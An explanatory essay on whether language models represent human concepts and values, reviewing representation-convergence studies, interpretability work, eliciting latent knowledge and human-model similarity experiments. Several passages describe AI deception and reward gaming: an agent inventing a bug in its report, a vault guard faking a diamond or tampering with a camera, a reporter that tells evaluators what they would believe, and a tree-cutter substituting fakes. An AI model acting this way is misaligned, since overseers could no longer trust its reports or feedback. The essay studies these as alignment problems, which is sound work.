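If natural abstractions exist, networks with different designs and training data should come to represent things in similar ways. The best-known evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's theory that an ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

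The internal numbers of a vision model and a language model have no common scale, so the researchers compared which things each model treats as alike. They took pictures with captions from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and listed the k nearest neighbours of each item i in both. The agreement between models A and B is the average over all items of

| N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i) | / k

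that is, the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. A score of 1 means that the lists always match. With 1,024 items and k = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues found that language models which were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Using a similar measure on 78 vision models, they found that those that performed well on a range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They suggest that models converge because few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best ones, and training favours simple solutions. But agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

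They also proved a result for an idealised world, in which every event leaves a complete record in every medium. Certain learners will then represent two observations a and b so that their similarity equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

where P(a, b) is the chance of finding them close together. If oaks and moss each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as chance would predict, and the value is log 10, or about 2.3. These frequencies belong to the events, so learners should arrive at the same similarities from pictures as from text. For colours, the researchers recovered roughly the same layout from both.

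Real media do not record everything. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey the experience of a total solar eclipse. They found that more detailed captions increased agreement, which fits the idea that missing information limits agreement. The free speech example raises a particular problem for anyone hoping to find values this way, because Huh and colleagues' evidence for convergence comes mostly from things that a camera can record.

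Later work has made the evidence harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Representations with more dimensions can have higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, this is the highest of 768 scores, so it can also be high by chance. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled which picture went with which caption and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones.

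After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore think that networks increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about the distances between them. For example, two networks might both place "oak" next to "beech" but disagree about how far either is from "plastic tree".

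Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may share a nearest neighbour just because there is nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model may match a picture of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, still taking ten neighbours, the agreement between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between models trained on the same kind of data stayed much more stable. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but organise the things within them differently. Stronger language models and richer captions did not close the gap.

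*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It separates the pattern of relations between items from the exact distances, and reports that the relations converge both locally and across the whole collection. It tests convergence across the whole collection with the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore adds little evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

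Shi and colleagues argue that these studies can disagree about the same networks because their tests differ in strength. Stretching all the distances in a representation without changing their order leaves every list of neighbours the same but can lower other measures of similarity. They also think the collapse that Koepke's team found is at least partly a matter of scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer to an item than ten out of 1,024. They attribute some of the drop after Gröger's correction to reporting the best-matching layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity to vision models still rose with the size of the language model. They regard convergence on a global scale as an open question.

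*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that agreement between models does not show that they have found a single underlying reality, since some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to. But a proxy for the human world model only has to match people, and whether it does is a separate empirical question. The evidence for natural abstractions is fairly good for categories like "tree" and "car", but weak for distinctions within a category, such as the one between a healthy wood and a convincing imitation.

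### What interpretability can locate

Suppose that the concepts are there. The best recent evidence that researchers can find and change them comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who studied several of Anthropic's Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for patterns that make a model inclined to say a particular word, now or later. If h_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ and h_final is the activity at the last layer, they compute

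J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

over a thousand passages of text. This measures how a small change in the middle of the network tends to affect its output. Combining J_ℓ with the model's own rule for turning final activity into words gives one direction for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Researchers can then read off which words are most active at any point.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Over many such trials, the swap put the new word among the model's top five candidates 88% of the time.

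The researchers then split the model's broader representation of each concept into the part that these word directions could describe and the remainder. The describable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, yet swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the describable part to the thoughts that people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the processing that keeps them breathing and upright.

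Some of the concepts found inside the network have moral content. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a model during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's constitution. They did not train it to behave differently in the tasks. They then tested it on 27 records of an agent that had looked for software bugs, found none, and made one up. The model had to report on progress, and a grader scored each report from 0 for confessing to 1 for presenting the invented bug as real.

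Training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were also more active inside the model before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed 176 directions for such words, the average rose to 0.22, while the same suppression left the untrained model at 0.25. In a second test, which gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive, training produced a larger improvement, but suppression reversed only part of it. These results show that simple patterns with moral meanings can influence what a model does. They are weaker evidence that one could find a model's values without help, because the researchers had chosen the principles and knew which words to look for.

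In another experiment, the team asked the model to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the option it had rejected into the beginning of its answer. The direction for the word "BUT", in capitals, became strongly active, much more so than when they inserted a factual mistake. The model still went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases. This activity in the "BUT" direction suggests that something in the network registered a conflict, but it doesn't show what the model's preference consisted of or how the network arrived at it.

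The lens can also miss concepts that are in use. When the team asked a model to predict the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, the model supplied one, but "adjective" appeared among the active words only when they asked the model to name the part of speech. A network might likewise use a standard of fairness that the lens doesn't show. The lens can only show concepts that a single entry in the model's vocabulary can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. If "owes", "Alice" and "Bob" are all active, we cannot tell who owes whom, and most questions of fairness depend on relations like that. Some lists can't be interpreted at all. Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the method sufficient on its own for monitoring a model's safety.

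### Recognising a representation of values

Better tools would remove some of these limits, but Wentworth identified a more basic difficulty in 2020: we don't know the type signature of human values, so we might fail to recognise them in a network even if we were looking at them. In programming, a type signature states what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns.

Someone searching for the concept of a tree knows roughly what to expect, a signal that goes up when a tree is present, but values could take several forms. They might be a function that assigns a number to each whole state of the world, in which case a single direction could represent them. They might consist of comparisons, so that nothing in the network scores a world by itself and a preference appears only when two options are considered together. They might also be a large collection of habits of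 judgment, each tied to certain situations, or a procedure that people use to revise their opinions when they discover a conflict. A search for one direction would completely miss the habits or the procedure. Wentworth thinks that human values are probably not a utility function, and Heylighen's argument that nobody could compute a complete one also suggests this.

Researchers would also need to check that a promising signal tracks human values and not something correlated with them. One reader of *Alignment By Default* pointed out that, in ordinary training data, satisfying people's values goes together with smiles, activity in the brain's reward system, and perhaps money in the bank. A neuron that tracks any of these will look much like one that tracks values, so researchers need cases where the two diverge. Such cases are easy to find for smiles, because everyone knows that a person can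 smile while miserable. Testing the signal is much harder on questions where people disagree or have never formed an opinion, because researchers then have no agreed answer to compare it with.

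## The view that language models capture what people say, not what they care about

What people say about their values usually correlates with those values, but developers train language models almost entirely on what people say. Sceptics therefore expect a model to represent human opinions very well, but doubt that it has a usable representation of what those opinions are about.

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, used to think that models trained on so much human data would learn to understand human values, and that developers would then only have to point a system at what it had learned. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a 2023 essay, he uses the concept of a tree to explain why he no longer expects this to work.

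### A procedure that a fake can fool

People decide whether something is a tree using some procedure in the brain that takes in what they see and touch and returns "tree" or "not a tree". Gao starts from the fact that a good fake can fool this procedure, especially in someone who knows little biology.

He then considers what a network needs to predict people. Suppose a woman mistakes a plastic tree for a real one. She will write about it as a tree and may water it. To predict this, a network needs to know what her procedure returns, so training on human writing should produce a good model of the procedure, including its errors.

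The crucial premise is that training gives the network much less reason to learn what is actually a tree. Let T be whether the object is a tree, R what the person's procedure returns, and S what the person goes on to say. In its strictest form, the premise is that

P( S | R, T ) = P( S | R )

so once a network has R, learning T would not improve its predictions.

If this is right, engineers who look inside a network for its concept of a tree will find R. That matters for Wentworth's proposal to retarget a system's search, which in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) starts by looking through the system's internal concepts for a good target. Plastic trees would meet the goal of a system that pursues R. Gao points out that simply training the system on people's ratings of how much things look like trees would have caused the same problem.

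### Three candidates for what "tree" means

A person who says "tree" is, in some sense, trying to refer to the real thing, and they can improve their idea of it by, for example, reading a biology textbook. So "actually a tree" might mean whatever the person would call a tree after enough study. A system that predicts the world better than people do might use a category that differs from both the person's current one and the one they would reach through study.

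| | What the person calls it now | What they would call it after study | What a better-informed model might track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing artificial tree | A tree | Not a tree | A steel frame with plastic leaves |
| Banana plant | A tree | Probably not a tree, since it has no wood | A giant herb with a stem of packed leaf bases |
| Aspen grove growing from one root system | Many trees | Unclear | One genetic individual with many stems |

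Study resolves whether an artificial tree is a tree, and it changes where the person draws the line on banana plants. It may not resolve how to count aspens, because two equally well-informed botanists could choose to count them differently. Gao admits that study may never reach a stable answer, may settle on something that isn't the real thing, or may take longer than any person has. The better-informed model may have no entry for "tree". What the person says now is the easiest of the three to define and the most useful for predicting people, but it includes plastic trees.

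### Why naming the concept may not help

Gao thinks that telling the system in English that you mean actual trees, and not things that look like trees, passes the problem on to whatever interprets the sentence. He imagines a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene to predict what a camera will show. The person understands that you want to know what is really there, but still has to work it out from the molecules. Similarly, a network might have one part that handles English and another that predicts the world, and it may not have learned to connect them if no training example required it.

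Gao also discusses Collin Burns's argument that the truth must be fairly easy to distinguish from what people believe. A list of correct answers to questions that nobody can yet answer, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) is true, would rule out anything in the network that only repeated human opinion. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 30 answers would pick out one candidate from about a billion. Gao accepts that the truth has a short description in this sense. But a very hard problem also has a short description, and solving it may take an enormous amount of computation, so a short description is not evidence that training will find the thing described.

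The comparison with molecules probably exaggerates the difficulty for today's language models, which predict text about trees and people, mostly in the words people use for them. It better describes a system that has learned mainly from sensors or its own experiments.

### Reporters that simulate and reporters that translate

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had already described a closely related problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show next, given its footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

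The video would look fine, but the predictor's internal activity must reflect the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, which uses that activity to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train the reporter on cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones.

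Two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables W into the person's variables, using the translation f from the pointers problem. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, and the translator would find the diamond's position and report "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator looks only at the video and the actions, x, and gives the answer a person would reach from them:

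the value z that maximises P_M( Z = z | x )

Here M is the person's model and Z is whether the diamond is there. The two reporters agree when people judge correctly. When the tampering fools people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the simulator scores better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

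The researchers later strengthened the example with a simulator that doesn't copy people's mediocre reasoning. It uses the same human model but applies a lot of computation to draw the best conclusions from it. Questions that people get wrong through carelessness would therefore not expose this simulator. Very hard questions might still distinguish it from a translator, because some conclusions require more computation than any computer can do, and a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done.

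Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable. A system is "robustly capable" if it makes the best possible choices, by the standard it was trained on, however conditions change. Their version of the human simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, whether the evaluator is a person or some other checking mechanism. They prove two things about it:

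- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn how those mistakes arise, every robustly capable system is a simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided the training method has no preference among robustly capable systems.

One of their examples is a network that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the network might learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

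The theorems show that honesty cannot be guaranteed, which is a weaker claim than that honest systems are unlikely. Real training does have biases, such as one towards simpler solutions, and real networks are never perfectly capable. The impossibility result also covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so it leaves open methods that examine the network's internal activity. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system use the same variables, which excludes cases like the aspen grove. They acknowledge that it is hard to say what an honest answer would be when the question refers to nothing in the system's model.

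### Many versions of what people say

A reader of *Alignment By Default* described a further difficulty to Wentworth. A network that predicts people very well may have a concept of human values, but it will probably also have concepts of what people say about values, perhaps one for each of many groups, such as nurses, economists or members of a particular church. If developers use ratings or written answers to pick out the concept of human values, the concepts of what people say are likely to match that data better, because ratings and answers are things that people say.

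The number of groups makes this worse. Suppose a network has 20 concepts of this kind, and each has a 10% chance of fitting the ratings better than the concept of values does. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them fits better is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The figures are invented and real groups overlap, but the example shows how the right concept could easily beat each rival and still lose to all of them combined.

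Wentworth largely agreed, and said this was the main reason he put the chance of success by transfer learning at only 10 to 20%. The reader suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that the second round of training would have to settle on something else, though they did not think this was likely to work. Deleting a concept of opinion without damaging the concept of values requires telling them apart, which is most of the original problem. Opinions may be easier to locate, however, because researchers can compare them with surveys.

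### Shadows and catalogues

Yudkowsky describes language models as having common sense about a "linguistic shadow" of the world, meaning the world as it appears in what people write. He has also argued that a network can only predict someone's next word really well by modelling the thoughts behind it, which takes more ability than writing the sentence did. He objects to letting a model's predictions of how people talk about morality direct a superintelligence.

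Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of the models in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, but consider his fears about superintelligence a distraction. They compare language models to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. In the same way, a model that judges a woodland passes on what foresters, walkers and estate agents have written about woods.

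Language models, like markets, summarise information and lose some of it in the process. Buyers can learn a lot about costs and demand from a market price, but the price may leave out the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate about rare or new ones. They also say that the models have no conception of truth and falsity, whereas people can act on the world and revise their picture of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi add that some of the summaries inside a network may not correspond to any human concept. Shalizi (2025) called the models "a new form of information retrieval" rather than minds.

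This account explains well why a model's answers resemble an informed public's, but its claim about truth is too strong for current models. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, such as writing a computer program that runs, and whether it runs doesn't depend on what people say about it. There is no comparable reward for judging correctly whether a friend is content. A summary of what many people wrote can also contain more than any one of them knew, as a market price does, so a model might judge a woodland better than most of the people whose writing it learned from.

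Some facts depend partly on what people say. Two people are married, for example, largely because certain institutions and communities say they are. Ye and Moore (2023) argue that language models already grasp constructions of human society such as gender, race and morality. Their argument is strongest for concepts that people create by talking and writing, because a model that learns what people say about such a concept has learned much of the concept itself. The argument doesn't extend to the health of a wood, which doesn't depend on what people say, and few people think that enough agreement could make cruelty good.

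### Whether a good predictor needs the truth

Gao's premise that T adds nothing once a network has R is vulnerable in two places. A network is never given R. It has to work out what a person will believe, and knowing what is true helps it do that. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 essay by Wentworth, made this point with students' mistakes in mathematics, which are easier to predict for someone who knows the correct answer. The commenter thought it also applied to values. People often try and fail to say what they would want if they thought harder, and a predictor will predict their attempts better if it has a clear idea of what they are trying to describe.

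The premise also fails when people discover their mistakes. The woman with the plastic tree may write a week later that it has melted next to the barbecue, and a network that tracked only her belief would not have predicted that. Human writing contains many such discoveries, and much of it comes from people who know more than the average reader. So text prediction gives some reward for tracking the truth, but mainly where the truth eventually shows up in what someone writes. Christiano and colleagues are worried about fakes that nobody ever detects, which leave no such evidence.

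Gao places much of his remaining hope in a different possibility, that "actually a tree" is a category any good model of the world would use or could easily produce. Translating might then be simpler for a reporter than simulating. He expects this to become less likely as systems become more capable, because he thinks their concepts will move further from ours.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth gives only about a 10 to 20% probability to the view that human concepts can't be reliably translated into the concepts advanced systems will think in. He considers his disagreement with Yudkowsky over this view the main difference between them. If the view is right, he thinks nearly every technical approach to alignment fails.

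Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons inside an AI system. He expects much larger differences between AI and human versions of what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", a category that a system might lack if it never experiences effort. Such a system might instead sort things by which of several methods works on them. He considers human values heavily reflective, since people care about such things as pain, delight and control over their own future.

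A good reply to this view is that anything that predicts people has to model what goes on inside them. A zoologist can learn what an animal fears without fearing the same things. Similarly, a capable language model will probably represent reflective human concepts, at least as facts about humans. But this reply also removes the reassuring part of the natural abstractions argument, because the concepts would be in the network as a result of people being in its data. Independently trained systems would have no reason to agree on these concepts except that they were all trained on data about people, and that data is mostly what people say.

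### When a fallible concept is good enough

People manage with fallible concepts every day. One reader asked Gao whether ordinary human concepts might be enough if we only want an honest, correctable system that helps build its successor, and nobody optimises very hard. Gao thought this plausible. He was disputing the claim that having human concepts somewhere inside a vastly superhuman system is enough for things to go well.

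The reader also asked why an AI system that started with ordinary human values would end up anywhere worse than human society, whose values also drift. Gao answered that people would endorse some kinds of drift and not others. He was concerned instead that a powerful system pursuing R would look for the easiest way to satisfy it, which in his example is to fill the universe with pictures of smiling humans.

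Another reader expected the problem to disappear once models learn by acting in the world while a person gives live feedback. The reader argued that a system repeatedly asked to cut down trees, and rewarded for doing so, would surely have to learn which things are trees. Gao replied that the system could cut down the tree and replace it with a papier-mâché one, or use any other trick the person can't detect. Live feedback would correct many ordinary misunderstandings, but the person giving it would still be using the same procedure.

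The woodland owner could therefore reasonably use a language model to compare two planting schemes from a forestry catalogue. The sceptics' argument applies once a system can invent plans whose faults neither she nor the people who wrote the training text would notice.

### The beliefs people would endorse

Demski agrees that the beliefs people display are the wrong thing to copy, but he doesn't want to replace them with a machine's better model. He proposes using a person's prior, meaning what they believe before seeing the evidence, together with how they would change their mind in response to it. He argues that people can't trust plans built on beliefs they reject, such as the belief that the moon is made of blue cheese.

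Demski argues that using the human prior has no downside when the machine is right in a way people could recognise. If you would trust the machine's model after learning how it was made, a system that reasons from your prior will come to trust it too. He means the prior people would endorse on reflection, including its ways of revising a concept like "tree". He doesn't mean the prior someone could extract from their behaviour or brains, because he thinks actual human beliefs are full of errors.

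Wentworth partly disagreed. He thinks there is probably a general way to translate between models, as long as it can report an error when a concept has no counterpart, as with ghosts. He accepted that something like Demski's approach would be needed for those errors. Another researcher asked how the proposed system could do better than a person if both have the same prior and the person already acts almost perfectly on it. She suggested that the system could have better instruments, including a computer that lets it consider hypotheses the person couldn't.

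Language models have a limited role under Demski's target. People write a great deal about how they changed their minds and which changes they are glad of. A model could learn from this writing how people revise their beliefs. But people also change their minds because of fashion, fatigue and propaganda, so something still has to separate those changes from the ones they would endorse.

### Observations that would favour each side

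Experimenters could test for simulation by using raters who know less than they do. For example, members of the public could judge the health of woods from written descriptions, while foresters establish the facts. The experimenters would train a reporter on a language model's internal activity, using only cases the public judged correctly, and then test it on cases that fooled the public, such as a dense green plantation with dying soil. Answers that matched the foresters' findings would favour those who expect to find human concepts inside the network, while answers that matched the public's judgments would favour Gao.

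The experimenters could then add mistaken labels to see how many it takes to turn the reporter into a simulator. They could also repeat the test on more capable models. Gao expects translation to become harder as models improve, so it would be evidence against his prediction if the reporter agreed with the foresters more often in stronger models.

Language models are also trained on text written by foresters, so a reporter that answers correctly about the plantation may only be simulating a better-informed person. To rule this out, the test would need facts that nobody knew when the training text was written but that someone established later, such as which of several apparently healthy woods already carried a disease.

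No expert holds the answers to questions of value, but a model can still predict how opinions will change. Researchers could ask it what a group of people will think about a contested question after a week of hearing evidence and arguing, then bring the group together and compare its prediction with their actual views. If the model could predict only the opinions people arrived with, it would fit the sceptics' description. If it also predicted changes of mind that surprised the participants, it would have learned something about where people's reasoning leads. Even so, a week of argument is much less than the reflection Demski has in mind, and participants might later regret some of the changes.

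## Whether language models organise concepts as people do

Researchers can compare language models with people much as Huh and colleagues compared networks with one another, by checking which things each treats as alike. If people and a model both judge a neglected orchard to be more like a neglected child than like a rusty car, that is some evidence that "neglected" means much the same to both. Psychologists have mapped human concepts this way for decades, and their methods work on language models with few changes.

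### How to compare two sets of concepts

Researchers can ask people and models to rate how similar two things are, or to pick the odd one out of three. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has judged the suit and the car to be the most similar pair, probably because both are man-made.

Whether people pair two objects depends on the context set by the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) points out that people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomato and milk are both food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. Researchers therefore show each pair with many third objects and measure its similarity as the share of trials in which people keep the pair together.

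The next step is to put the similarities for every pair into a table, called a similarity matrix, and see how closely a person's matrix agrees with a model's. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Oak and artificial tree | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Oak and moss | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Moss and artificial tree | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The person would call the moss the odd one out, while the model would choose the artificial tree. To measure their overall agreement, researchers often rank the pairs from most to least similar and calculate Spearman's correlation,

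ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair. The person and the model swap the top two pairs and agree on the last, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. This procedure is called representational similarity analysis.

The score measures agreement with people, including their mistakes, so a low score is not always a fault in the model. In the example, the person groups by appearance, and the model's grouping would be more useful to the woodland owner.

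Comparing how people and models organise concepts also requires a baseline, because people don't fully agree with one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on figurative language and found that people's similarity matrices correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.85. The models' judgments of individual sentences agreed fairly well with people's, but their similarity matrices agreed much less. Even on sarcasm and Gen Z slang, where the models improved in a second study, the correlations were only 0.55 to 0.75. The gap suggests a real difference in structure, because although each similarity picks up the errors in two judgments, this lowers the correlations between people too.

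### Concepts inferred from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that text alone can produce a human-like structure in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave models a "reverse dictionary" task, which involves supplying a word from a description such as "Earth's natural satellite". This avoids the ambiguity of single words like "bat". Their main model was Llama 3 70B, an open model that was pre-trained but not post-trained. It gave the exact word 80% of the time after one worked example and 89% after 24.

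The researchers used the network's internal activity during this task to represent each concept. They then checked whether the similarities between concepts depended on the examples the model had seen. The similarities were stable, at least within this task. The similarity matrix from one example correlated at 0.80 with the matrix from 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples.

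It also agreed with people on several tests. The model's similarities for a standard set of word pairs correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The representations also contained information about individual features, such as speed and size. People rate cheetahs near the top of the animals for speed but near the middle for size. The researchers tested 52 such combinations of a category and a feature, and for 48 of them the model's scale correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. The median correlation was 0.82.

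The odd-one-out results were weaker. The model's representations predicted 52.4% of human choices, where guessing would get 33.3% and disagreement between people limits any predictor to about 67.7%. That is a little over half of the possible improvement on guessing. An older method that gives each sense of a word its own list of numbers reached 49.7%, only slightly less. The large model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. It was at somewhat of a disadvantage, because people saw pictures and the model was given only descriptions.

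Ningyu Xu and colleagues also caution that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text. A model could therefore have human-like representations of concepts and still give answers that don't reflect them.

### Millions of odd-one-out choices

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), by contrast, studied only what models answer in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion trios. Over 12,000 people had already judged 4.7 million of these, so the team gave the same trios to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures.

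The team then summarised each set of choices with a method that researchers had designed for human data. It gives every object 66 numbers, none below zero, and adjusts them to predict the choices. If s_ij is the sum of the products of the matching numbers for objects i and j, the predicted chance that i and j stay together when k is the third object is

exp(s_ij) / ( exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk) )

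For example, if the three pairs have values of 2, 1 and 0, the first pair stays together 67% of the time. The meanings of the 66 dimensions are not set in advance, but most are easy to name. One is high for animals, another for food and another for electronics.

Of the 66 dimensions for ChatGPT-3.5, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. For Gemini, which received images of the objects, the number was 42. This is substantial agreement, but 0.4 is a low threshold, since two dimensions with that correlation share only 16% of their variation.

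People had dimensions for red, white and black that neither model matched. The models divided some categories more finely than people did, separating livestock from wild animals, and vegetables from fruit. Gemini also had an insect dimension that combined two human ones, for animals and for disgusting things. A model that associates disgust mainly with insects may judge insects much as people do but misjudge other things that people find disgusting.

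The study tested early models, but a small comparison with GPT-4 still found notable differences from people. The definitions given to the text model also seldom mentioned an object's colour, which may partly explain why it lacked colour dimensions.

Du and colleagues found a further reason for caution in open models, whose internal activity they could examine. For Qwen2-VL, which handles both text and images, similarities derived from its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those derived from its internal activity correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Anyone who asks a model for its judgment mainly needs human-like answers, but Wentworth's plan to write a concept into a system's goal depends on the internal activity, which matched people less closely in Qwen2-VL.

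### Agreement on feeling, smell and movement

The missing colours suggest that agreement depends on the kind of feature. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to repeat two large surveys in which people had rated words on 18 features. Seven were general, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete something is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body.

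The test was whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4 passed on all seven general features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. The other models did much worse, and none passed on any sense or body part.

The team then treated each word as a list of ratings and compared the distances between words. This matters because "pasta" and "roses" may have similar ratings for smell, but "pasta" is much closer to "noodles" once sight and taste are included. For the GPT models, agreement with people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general features, and 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement.

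Training on images seems to help. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features most closely related to sight, and how closely a feature related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM. The newer models also differed from the older ones in many other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement.

The results on general features look encouraging for values. All four models' ratings of how pleasant words are matched individuals' ratings more closely than those individuals' ratings matched one another. This is probably because a model's ratings resemble an average, in which personal quirks cancel out. But the instructions were to rate how exciting "human beings think each word is". The study therefore shows that models can describe how people feel about words, which Gao and other sceptics would expect, but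 it is weaker evidence about how the models themselves organise concepts.

### Categories and their best examples

People also treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised data from classic 1970s psychology experiments on this, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared the data with more than 40 models.

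The researchers grouped the items by their representations in each model and scored the groups against the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. All the models scored above chance, with an average of about 0.45 for the representations at the input and 0.55 for those at each model's best layer. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word lists from years before modern language models did nearly as well as many of them. So the broad categories seem to be easy to learn from text, and getting them right is weak evidence that a model understands them well.

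On typicality, however, most models' correlations with human ratings were below 0.2. These figures came from static embeddings, the numbers that represent a word before the network processes it. A model might well represent robins as typical birds in a later layer, or say so if asked. The result shows only that static embeddings capture little about typicality.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress their concepts more than people do. They measure this with

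L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

where I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and β sets how much the distances count. If eight animals form two groups of four, knowing the group gives 1 bit. If they form four pairs, it gives 2 bits. Low values of L mean few, simple groups whose members lie close together. The models' groupings scored better than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that people keep apparently inefficient detail because it makes their concepts more flexible.

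That conclusion may be right, but the comparison favours the models. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which minimises distances to each group's centre in the model's own space, so human categories were always likely to score worse. Du's odd-one-out data offer more independent support. Explaining people's choices about an object took 7 to 13 dimensions, compared with 3 to 8 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini, so the people seem to have used more features of each object.

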